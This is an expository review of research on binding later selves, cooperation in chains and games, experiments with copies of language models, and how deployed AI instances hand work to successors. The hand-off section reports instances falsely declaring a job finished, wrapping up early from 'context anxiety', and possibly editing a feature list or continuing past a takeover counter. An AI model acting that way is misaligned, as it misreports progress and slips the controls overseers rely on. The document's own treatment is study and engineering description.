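Experimenters can't have a person negotiate with their later self. They have instead offered people ways to bind their later selves, placed strangers in chains where each group affects only the groups after it, and let strangers talk to and punish each other. The chains are especially useful because they separate two facts that could each explain how an earlier self behaves, namely that the later self can't reply and that it is the same person. In a chain, later groups can't reply to earlier ones either, but they are different people, so shared identity can't explain how the earlier groups behave.

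### Locked savings

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines on a savings account that clients could not draw on until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only added feature. With documentation, clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Most clients also bought a locked box for small deposits. The bank kept the key, but the box was easy to break.

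The study followed 1,777 current and former clients, randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited one group, talked about saving and offered the account. They gave the second group the same talk without the offer and did not visit the third. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account. The table compares everyone in the offer group, whether or not they accepted, with the other two groups.

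| Twelve months later | Against clients left alone | Against clients who only had the talk |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average change in savings at the bank | 411 pesos more | 288 pesos more |
| Chance that savings had risen | 10.2 points higher | 5.6 points higher |
| Chance that savings had risen by over 20 per cent | 10.1 points higher | 6.4 points higher |

The 411 pesos were worth about eight dollars, or four-fifths of the average starting balance. That result is statistically weak, and the 288 pesos could easily be due to chance. But a few clients who move large sums can distort an average. The two lower rows limit their influence and give clearer evidence that the account had an effect that the talk alone did not.

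Ashraf and colleagues also asked clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5 per cent were more patient about the distant choice. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, while the result for men was unclear. Another 19.8 per cent of clients were less patient about the distant choice. The researchers reasonably attribute this mostly to noise, but noise probably explains some of the 27.5 per cent too. Laboratory results can look much cleaner. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, cite an experiment in which over 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one as both moved further into the future.

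The account stopped later selves from taking money out but couldn't make them put any in. Clients could arrange automatic transfers, but only 2 of the 202 did, partly because many rarely used the account the money would have come from. So even with this account, the earlier self relied on later ones to continue the plan.

People can also choose the wrong device. *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine savings account, with fixed instalments and a default penalty that clients set themselves. Average savings rose a great deal, yet more than half of the clients who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Defaulting can leave someone worse off than having no device. If the woman in the example sets herself a penalty of 3 for taking the 9, she still takes it at t1, because 9 − 3 = 6 is more than the 5 that waiting is worth to her then. Judged from t0, this outcome is worth half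 of 6, or 3, whereas with no device she would have had 4.5. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve trials of such accounts and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

### Self-set deadlines

For two decades, the best-known experiments on binding oneself came from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Some had a deadline every week, some chose their own deadlines, and some had a single deadline at the end. The paper reported that weekly deadlines worked best and a single deadline worked worst, with self-chosen deadlines in between. The results seemed to show that people foresee their own weakness but don't bind themselves tightly enough.

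That evidence no longer stands. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that the journal withdrew the paper on 2 September 2026. Days earlier, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) had examined a data file sent from Ariely's email account to another researcher in 2006. Of the 20 people with only a final deadline, 18 had a "twin" with exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts and an ID number ten higher or lower. The difference between the groups with weekly deadlines and a single deadline was also implausibly large, at 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people within a group vary), whereas the average heights of men and women differ by only about 1.8. The three concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. Ariely has accepted that the data are unreliable and says he doesn't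 know how this happened. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, asked for the retraction.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 120 people at an American university and found that deadlines made almost no difference. According to their 2024 draft, each text was a few pages of computer-generated postmodern prose with 100 mistakes, and participants earned 20 cents for every mistake they found and lost two dollars for every day they were late. The draft also reports that everyone in the original data submitted every text, whereas 51 people in the replication never submitted even the first, including 19 who never logged in after the opening meeting.

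Even so, 37 of the 40 people who could set themselves earlier deadlines for the first two texts did so. In his response to the data analysis, Wertenbroch also distinguishes people's demand for ways to bind themselves, which held up, from the benefit they get, which did not. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) had already found a similar gap between demand and benefit in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, where deadlines were stricter and only finished tasks were paid.

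The 37 may have set deadlines simply because they thought a sensible participant would, rather than because their earlier selves foresaw trouble and took precautions. In 2022 Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested a similar possibility with about 1,250 gym members. They offered contracts that paid out only if the member came often enough, as an alternative to the same money with no conditions. Many people accepted, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted contracts that paid out only if they came *less* often, and hardly anyone needs protection from both too much and too little exercise. Telling members more about how far people overestimate their future visits reduced the demand for contracts, although on the simple theory someone who learns that her later self is unreliable should want to bind it more.

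So a person who accepts a commitment device may be in conflict with a later self, or may just be confused, agreeable or hopeful. The bank's clients are somewhat better evidence of such conflict than the proofreaders, since their acceptance was at least related to their answers about waiting. Ainslie and Schelling can still point to particular people who lock things away for good reason, but the experiments don't support assuming that everyone who accepts a commitment device is trying to constrain a later self.

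### Choosing in series

Ainslie's theory that people resist temptation by treating today's choice as a test case for later ones is harder to test than a savings account, because it concerns only a way of thinking. In an experiment published in 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, first with money and then with pizza. Students who had to choose once for a whole series picked the larger rewards more often than students who chose one at a time. Students also became more patient, but to a lesser degree, when the experimenters only suggested that today's choice might predict later ones. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, counts the effect of choosing for a whole series among the main experimental findings that support his account.

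The larger effect is weak evidence of a truce between selves. A student who chooses once for the whole series is using a commitment device, because her later selves have nothing left to decide. If her preferences are hyperbolic, adding up the rewards will favour waiting, as it did for the woman once she had at least ten choices to consider. Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats also became more willing to wait when a single choice delivered a series of rewards, though nobody thinks rats make truces with their later selves.

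The suggestion that a choice might predict later ones is closer to what Ainslie means, because every later choice stayed open. The suggestion worked, but that doesn't show that bargaining was the reason. As Ferrero argued, a student who learns that she is likely to repeat today's choice has an ordinary reason to take it more seriously. An experimenter who mentions this likelihood may also be hinting at the answer she ought to give. Telling these explanations apart would require following people who lapse once to see whether their confidence falls before their conduct worsens.

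### Strangers in a chain

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, had people play a game in which nobody they helped could repay them. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for a new group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. The chain model of giving predicts that a purely selfish player would take 20.

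In the 20 games where each person decided alone, 68 per cent of players took their fair share of 10 units or less. The pools still ran down, usually because a minority in each group took far more than its share. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only 4 passed on a full pool. Two third groups received one, and no fourth group did.

The researchers then ran 20 games in which each of the five members voted for an amount and everyone took the median vote. Every pool lasted until the end of its game. The share of players who asked for 10 or fewer rose to 88 per cent.

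For a rough estimate of the voting rule's own effect, suppose that cooperators always ask for 10 and everyone else asks for 20. The pool then refills without a vote only if all five cooperate, but three cooperators are enough if there is a vote.

| Players who cooperate | Pool refills without a vote | Pool refills with a vote |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 68 per cent | 15 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 88 per cent | 53 per cent | 99 per cent |

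The voting rule would help a great deal even if it changed nobody's mind. Hauser and colleagues think it also changed some minds, because people who cared about later groups no longer had to fear that another player would make their restraint pointless. The advantage mostly disappeared when only three of the five players had to follow the vote and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations built from the players' actual decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations if the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent if it bound only three. Voting still worked fairly well when another generation was less likely to follow or when restraint cost more, though the higher cost weakened it more.

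Later groups had no say in these decisions. The vote gave members of one group power over each other, which helped people they would never hear from. It resembles a commitment device that most of the group imposes on the rest. A person who faces temptation alone has no colleagues to outvote her, though she can ask others to restrain her, as Ulysses asked his crew.

Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher studied chains in which the earlier players could also leave advice. Pairs of strangers played a version of the battle of the sexes, like the two copies whose developers wanted different file formats. A successor then took over each player's role, and the player earned a share of the successor's winnings. In 2003 Schotter and Sopher reported that advice was much better than a record of earlier rounds alone at establishing a convention about who should give in. Successors couldn't ask what the advice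 meant or bargain over it. They could ignore it, as a later self can ignore a plan, but they often followed it. Advisers had a reason to be honest because they shared in their successors' winnings, so the result may not hold for advisers with nothing at stake.

### People who can answer

Experimenters have collected far more data on people who can respond to each other. Most of it comes from social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma, often with more than two players. In 2010 Daniel Balliet pooled 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about 1.0 standard deviation on average. Talking face to face had a larger effect (1.2 standard deviations) than written messages (0.5).

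Messages about what one will do don't change the payoffs, so players who cared only about money and met only once would have no reason to believe them. Talk must work at least partly through things the simple models leave out, such as feeling bound by a promise or being on the same side. The results are therefore hard to use as evidence for bargaining, because people who talk before a dilemma may haggle over terms or may just reassure each other. The vote in the chain also provided reassurance.

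Punishment is a clearer kind of reply. A 2011 review by Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange found that punishing people who hold back raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. Rewarding people who contribute had a somewhat smaller effect, though the difference could be chance. In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and changed the groups every round, so that no two students met twice. After each round, a student could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone else in the group. Students who paid could not earn the money back through that person's better behaviour, but many paid anyway. Contributions rose when students could punish each other and fell when they could not.

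The punished students applied the lesson in their new groups. So, as in the pension game, punishment could work between people who never met again, as long as the person punished still had money to lose and choices to make. A group that has emptied the pool and left the laboratory can no longer be punished, and neither can an earlier self.

Replies can also make things worse. In some of the 16 cities that Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues compared in 2008, players often punished people who had contributed more than the punishers did. Every punishment also destroys money, so a group can contribute more and still finish poorer.

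### Lack of reply and sameness of person

Subtracting the results for chains from the results for people who can answer would not measure the value of a reply, because the games are too different. Hauser and colleagues had no version in which later groups could reward or punish earlier ones, and none in which the same five people came back.

The chain does show that people can exercise restraint without a reply or a shared identity, since most players held back for strangers who could do nothing for them. But without a reply, nobody could make a group reconsider once it had taken too much, so any remedy had to be in place beforehand. The woman at t0 is in the same position. On this point, the lack of reply seems to matter more than whether the later party is oneself, because strangers in a chain and successive selves both have to rely on rules, advice and restraint.

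Sameness also links a person's decisions. Imagine the game with one person in each generation, and suppose 68 per cent of people would leave enough for the next. Five different people would keep the pool going through all five decisions with a probability of 0.68⁵, about 15 per cent. If one person made all five decisions and always acted the same way, the probability would be 68 per cent. It is higher because one good decision makes the next more likely, without any self replying to another. Real people are less consistent than this, as the gym and the savings accounts suggest, but they are surely more like themselves than like a random stranger.

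These results only partly apply to AI models. The vote worked because the five people disagreed and the moderate ones outnumbered the greedy. If five copies of a model all choose alike and cooperate 68 per cent of the time, the pool refills 68 per cent of the time with or without a vote, because there is never a minority to overrule. Punishment worked because students disliked losing money, but an instance that is about to end may have nothing it minds losing. The savings accounts also give no reason to think that an instance overvalues immediate rewards. If it abandons a plan, it may just have lost track of the text in which it made the plan.

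The effect of talk is harder to judge in language models. They learn from human writing, so they may make and keep promises much as people do, and they may recognize a famous game from descriptions of it. If they behave like Balliet's players, they could be imitating people without sharing the motives that made talk work.

Experiments with people also leave out the case that matters most for simultaneous instances, in which the parties are alike in the way one person's successive selves are but can reply to each other. An experimenter can create this case by running two copies of the same model, which is impossible with human participants.

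## Experiments with copies of one language model

Two copies of a language model can play a game without contact, while seeing each other's past moves, or while exchanging messages. Researchers have tried each setup since 2025, though rarely in the same experiment.

### One move and no contact

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a single move in a prisoner's dilemma. They varied the other player's stated similarity to the model from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each step. The players could not exchange messages or see each other's move. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

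Six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating as the stated figure rose, completing the change between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its answers when the figure was 80 per cent, then went back to defecting as the figure rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Neither player in this experiment could influence the other's move. They could not remove each other's options, leave reminders or make offers, so the experiment did not test binding or bargaining. Telling a model that the players are similar can raise cooperation only if the model believes that the two moves are correlated and treats its own move as evidence of the other's. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, since they mostly presented cooperation as the better move for themselves and seldom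 mentioned the players' total payoff.

A model's belief that the other player is similar can affect its choice even if the belief is false. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The models also had to guess what the other player would do if it didn't make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), cooperation has the higher expected payoff above 71 per cent similarity if a player who doesn't match does the opposite. If that player defects regardless, which the models assumed more often, cooperating at similarity b has an expected payoff of 3b and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better when b exceeds one third.

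Sinishaw and colleagues tested how similarly copies of a model choose, using 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games. Each copy knew that its counterparts ran on the same model but couldn't contact them. On the researchers' scale, 0 is an outcome that self-interested players could reach by choosing independently, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma. Several smaller models scored above 0 when copies had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ, which shows that the copies' choices were correlated.

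### A signal without a reply

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which influence runs one way. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess the animal, which is hidden from him by a wall. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but they have no agreed code and Bob can't ask what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline and gain half a point. They share all gains and losses. Without a code, the best plan is for Alice to remove the wall and Bob to name the animal he sees, which guarantees them 5 points.

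The researchers put each position to each model 100 times. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't identify Bob. When the prompt said that Bob was an identical instance of the same model, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information. If cats and dogs are equally likely, his guess is worth nothing on average, and he does better by declining.

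The models acted as if copies would share a natural code, but their choices showed no consistent code. Gemini 3 Pro did better in the version that left the partner unidentified, because it always used the light to mean a cat and so could coordinate with itself. Newer models show no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

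Alice is like a person who marks a calendar for later, except that a person's later self usually remembers what the mark means. Hayler and colleagues supplied some of this missing background by giving both players the same short statement of general principles for coordinating. Pairs of different models that received the statement consistently took the safe 5 points. It worked somewhat like a plan, since both players had it before the game and neither needed an answer from the other.

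### Watching and adjusting

Copies that can see what happened in the last round can respond to each other, but this two-way influence may not help them if they respond in the same way. In one task from DivvyBench, the benchmark introduced in *Theory of Scene*, two copies had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them picked it. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, the copies never finished. Both picked the same ball, saw that they had collided, and switched to the same alternative. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify which balls each copy should pick.

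The collisions affected what each copy did next, but they affected both copies alike. Agents did much better with a procedure for working out a division of labour from the labels and the scene. Across the whole benchmark, they succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time with this procedure, compared with 71.1 per cent when each tried to predict its partner.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) studied a repeated game with a conflict of interest. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally between the two players. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so the giver lost 0.2 points and the pair gained 0.6. After every round, the players learned the total contributed, so each could work out what the other had given.

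In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of instructions. Some prompts described the opponent as another AI agent, while others falsely gave it the model's own name. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, the false name lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, the paper's results table shows contributions rising by about 2 to 3 points, although a sentence in the text describes a fall.

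In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the differences from the first study shrank to less than a point, and several changed sign. Claude Sonnet 4's responses in the first study had sometimes mentioned the constant reminders, so the reminders may have made it suspicious.

Each model actually played against copies of itself only in the third study, three at a time, for 50 games under each set of instructions. A copy could retaliate against a free-rider only by contributing less, which would also hurt the other two. All three studies compared prompts with and without the model's name, while the players' view of past rounds stayed the same. The experiments therefore test how a label affects cooperation, but not how the ability to respond affects it.

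Punishment lets agents respond more precisely. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a similar game with 20 tokens each. In every round, each agent first chose a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or take three away. The table includes figures from an earlier experiment with people. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

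| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The paper's title attributes free-riding to reasoning, and o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, fits that claim. o3-mini fits less well, since it produced no free-riders at medium reasoning effort. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

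The most cooperative models, Llama and DeepSeek, gave roughly one punishment for every twenty rewards, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Fear of punishment therefore probably doesn't explain much of the models' cooperation. The agents also had little chance to settle anything between themselves. They couldn't send messages, and the researchers shuffled their identifiers every round, so an agent couldn't recognise the one that had punished it.

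Comparing fixed partners with changing ones would show whether it matters that the same party can respond again. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tried this with five small models, but the changing partner also had no memory, so either factor could explain a difference between the conditions. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition once per model, for 100 rounds, and they report no statistical tests.

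### What a group settles on

Groups of copies can settle on something their members wouldn't choose alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. The agents remember only their own recent encounters. They never learn that they belong to a group, according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, who describes the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

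Flint and colleagues tested four models, using only one model in each group. They measured an agent's own preference by its choice before it had any memories. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but only groups of six or more reversed this preference. With "her" and "his", individual agents on all four models had nearly the same slight preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

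This happens because an agent's response to a mismatch can't be predicted from its first choice. Suppose that agents start by choosing word A 70 per cent of the time. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch they choose B 60 per cent of the time. If two agents only ever meet each other, they keep using the first word they match on. They have a 49 per cent chance of matching on A at the first attempt, and about a 62 per cent chance of eventually settling on A.

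In a very large group, each agent's next partner is someone new, so agents that match in one round can mismatch in the next. In the second round, the agents that matched on A, 49 per cent of the group, choose it again. So do 40 per cent of the agents that mismatched, who make up 42 per cent of the group. A's share therefore falls from 70 to 66 per cent, then to 61, 57, 52 and 47 per cent, and keeps falling until everyone uses B. The same rule makes A more likely to win in a pair but B certain to win in a very large group. Flint and colleagues' agents remember more than one encounter, but their choices also depend on what they remember.

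Agents in such a group can influence each other, often through third parties. They don't bargain or propose terms, and they have no conflict to settle because both players in an encounter always receive the same points. The result comes from many small adjustments, without anyone forming a plan for the group.

For the largest groups, the researchers simulated agents using probabilities taken from the models beforehand, instead of running the models at every step. They first checked that this method agreed closely with direct runs. They defined bias narrowly, as a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports related results for three models, including GPT-5 mini. In groups of 20 to 500, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as the group got larger.

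### When copies can talk

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) compared how language models played games with and without messages. They used four small models, four games including the prisoner's dilemma, and 19,200 pairs that played ten rounds each. In half the pairs, both players wrote a non-binding one-sentence message before every round and read the other's message before moving. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Players with messages also chose the mutually beneficial action more often and earned more.

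Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen's players changed their action after every round. In the two games for which the researchers give details, most alternating pairs switched in step, with both players choosing one action and then both choosing the other. Two players who copied each other's last move couldn't produce this pattern, because they would repeat any action they had both just taken. So the copies looked correlated rather than responsive to each other, and much of the benefit of messages may have come from interrupting the alternation.

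What agents write also matters, because they can coordinate their actions without making offers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gave two trading agents in a simulated market a channel for messages of up to 30 words. Many messages proposed acting together, but none contained words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "cheat", and only ten contained a phrase beginning "if you", which might introduce a conditional offer. These agents ran on small models, and stronger models might bargain more.

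*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages generally helped in the prisoner's dilemma but did little in the battle of the sexes, and sometimes made coordination slightly worse. If the players had used messages mainly to bargain, the messages would probably have helped in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

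Knowing about a communication limit can affect agents' cooperation more than the limit itself. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studied groups of four different models that could earn the highest payoff only if all four cooperated. Each agent broadcast one word before moving. When agents could see only their two neighbours' words and were told about this limit, all four cooperated in 5 per cent of rounds. When the same limit applied but the prompt mentioned neither it nor the number of players, all four cooperated in every round. The researchers suspect that knowing about the limit made agents uncertain about the players whose words they couldn't see.

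No published experiment seems to compare no channel, a one-way channel and a two-way channel among copies whose interests partly conflict. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) compares three communication structures, but its agents share a score for completing tasks, so they have little to bargain over. Mediratta and colleagues also tested coding agents under several arrangements, but these differed in more than the direction of influence.

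### A test of the channel itself

A direct test could use the two copies whose developers want different file formats. For each file, a copy would again score 3 if both choose its own developer's format, 2 if both choose the other developer's format and 0 if their choices don't match. With two files, the copies could trade. If they choose each developer's format once, both score 5. If they choose the format A's developer wants both times, A scores 6 and B scores 4. Both copies would know these scores and make their final choices separately.

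The experimenters would assign pairs at random to four conditions:

- Neither copy can send messages.
- A can write to B, but B cannot reply.
- A and B write in turn.
- A and B write in turn, but A receives replies that B's counterparts wrote in other runs.

The last condition is needed because extra text might make a model's behavior steadier even if the text isn't a reply to anything. Every condition with messages should allow the same total amount of text.

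If A cares only about its own score and B can't reply, A should announce its own format for both files. B then does best to go along, because a score of 4 is better than nothing. If B can reply, it can refuse and propose using each format for one file. A writes its opening message before B can reply, so a fairer opening in the two-way condition would be due to A anticipating B's reply. If A concedes after B objects, that would be due to B's influence, provided that A doesn't concede as often to replies from other runs.

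The experimenters should repeat all four conditions with a shared score, giving each copy the sum of both scores. The copies would still need to match, but neither would gain by having its own format chosen.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| :- | :- |
| Copies match as often without messages as with them | Correlation |
| Messages reduce mismatches, but B's format prevails no more often when B can reply | Coordination without bargaining |
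| A's opening is fairer when B can reply, and A rarely changes it afterwards | Anticipation of B's reply |
| B's format prevails more often after real replies, and only when scores are separate | Bargaining |

To connect the test to successive selves, A would make its choices and end before B started in half of the one-way runs. If B behaved the same whether or not A was still running, the lack of a reply would matter, but running at the same time would not. The experimenters should also pair each model with a different model, to see whether replies have less effect between copies than between different models. Given what El Mir and colleagues found, they should tell some pairs about the limits on their channel and not tell others.

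Four conditions, two ways of scoring and two kinds of partner make 16 groups. With 200 runs in each group, the experimenters could estimate a proportion to within about seven percentage points. That makes 3,200 runs, far fewer than Lorè and colleagues needed. The prompts should describe the files and the scores without using words like "negotiate", which might lead a model to act out a negotiation even when the scores give it no reason to.

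## How deployed instances hand on work and work side by side

Developers already use both arrangements that such a test would compare. They run a chain of instances, each handing its work to the next, when a job is too long for one instance, and run many instances at once when a job divides into parts. Most evidence about either practice comes from the developers themselves, usually in engineering posts about what went wrong and what they changed.

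### What an ending instance leaves behind

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness (the program that starts instances and gives them tools) can either compact the context or reset it. Compacting replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary so that the same instance can carry on. Resetting ends the instance and starts a new one that reads whatever the first one left. Only a reset is strictly a hand-off, but compaction resembles one because the instance then has only a summary of its earlier work.

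Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares a long job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. The routine, which *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* also summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. The first instance writes a script that starts the software, opens a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a set of files.
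2. The same instance expands the user's short request into a list of features and marks them all as failing. For a clone of Anthropic's own chat website, the list had over 200 entries.
3. Each later instance begins by reading the progress file and the version history to find out where the work stands.
4. It picks one feature, builds it and tries it out in a browser.
5. It saves the new version, marks the feature as passing, leaves an update for the next instance and ends.

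These records overlap, which is useful because each has a different weakness. The progress file contains only what an instance thought worth passing on. The version history shows what it changed, but often not why. The feature list shows how much remains, but not what the last instance was in the middle of doing. A successor can also run the software to see whether a feature works. It can ignore the notes, rewrite them or undo its predecessor's changes. But if the progress file contains the line "fixed the login problem" and there were two login problems, the successor can't ask which one its predecessor meant.

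An early instance also cannot make its successors follow the list. The developers' rule allows later instances to change only the mark that shows whether a feature passes. The list is in JSON, a data format that models are less likely to edit casually than ordinary text, but an instance that can write to the file can still break the rule.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a stricter method. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set up automatic tests to keep out changes that broke working code. This is closer to a commitment device, such as Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, except that Carlini imposed the constraint on the Claude instances and they did not choose it themselves.

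### How hand-offs fail

Anthropic found two common failures when it ran Claude on long jobs without this routine. Sometimes an instance tried to build the whole application at once and filled its context window halfway through a feature. Its successor found half-written, unexplained code, had to guess what had happened, and spent a lot of time getting the basic application to work again. At other times, an instance that started late in a project saw that a good deal already worked and declared the job finished. The feature list helps with the second problem because it shows a successor what remains, such as 140 features when 60 of 200 are marked as passing.

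A successor may also make little use of its notes. One developer at PhotoStructure had the impression that Claude wrote to its memory file enthusiastically but rarely consulted it in any meaningful way. Notes that a successor does follow can be out of date, and slides for a course at UT Austin advise programmers to delete obsolete ones because stale instructions mislead every future session. A person misled by an old note will probably distrust it the next time, but a fresh instance doesn't remember the last one's trouble, so the note can keep misleading instances until one of them, or a person, corrects it.

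Too much detail can also do harm. In one of Anthropic's projects, an engineer had a planning instance expand a request of one to four sentences into a full specification for an application. The engineer told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread to all the later work. The result was a partial plan of the kind Bratman describes, which left the details for later instances to settle.

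Anthropic observes that an instance also has to decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a way to postpone part of that decision. The system keeps a log of everything that happened, stored outside the context window, and an instance can fetch any stretch of it, such as the events leading up to a particular action. A successor with the log has far more information than one with only a summary, but it still has to work out what its predecessor meant.

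If a full log preserved the whole context of the instance that wrote an unclear note, a developer could load that context into a new instance on the same weights and ask it what the note meant. The successor and the revived author would then be simultaneous instances, as a person's successive selves can't be, and they could even bargain over what to do next. The revived author still couldn't change anything it had done before it stopped.

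An instance sometimes seems to anticipate running out of context and changes how it works before any hand-off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic found that resets stopped the habit but compaction didn't. The habit was gone in the next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic said the resets had become "dead weight". Lessons about hand-offs may therefore not carry over to new models.

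The notes an instance inherits may come from several predecessors. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns, such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memory that later instances use. Developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) adds that dedicated agents do the reviewing, and that the memory now has version records, permissions and controls on simultaneous changes. The version records might show when a line changed, but the line may combine what several instances wrote with the reviewing agent's interpretation, so even a revived instance might not be able to explain it.

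### Making sure the first instance has stopped

If the first instance keeps running after a hand-off, or wakes up later, two instances may both act as the rightful successor. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* sets out a procedure to prevent this:

1. The old process stops accepting work, and the system raises a counter that shows which process is in charge. From then on, the system rejects work that carries the old number.
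2. The system saves the agent's memory and unfinished tasks, and checks the saved copy.
3. It loads the copy on the new machine, checks it again, and only then lets the new process start work.

In one trial, a model on a laptop tidied four records. A desktop computer took over the saved result and added up the totals, while the laptop refused to start again. In another, the researchers killed a process before it replied to a request. A second process finished the task, and the system rejected a reply submitted under the first attempt's code.

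Here the designers block a channel from the earlier process to the later one, following the paper's principle that copying an agent's memory doesn't copy its authority. A late reply might contain something useful, but accepting it could mean doing the same thing twice, such as sending a customer two messages.

The evidence for the procedure is limited because people supervised the trials and the tasks were simple. The rules also work only on processes that respect the counter, so a copy that ignored it and still had working passwords could keep going. The paper leaves to future work how instances meant to run at the same time should reconcile their work and share responsibility. Developers who run instances in parallel have had to make up such rules as they went along.

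### A lead instance and its subordinates

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead instance reads the question and saves a plan to memory, in case it exceeds its context window. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context and its own part of the question. They search and report back, and the lead either writes an answer or starts more subagents.

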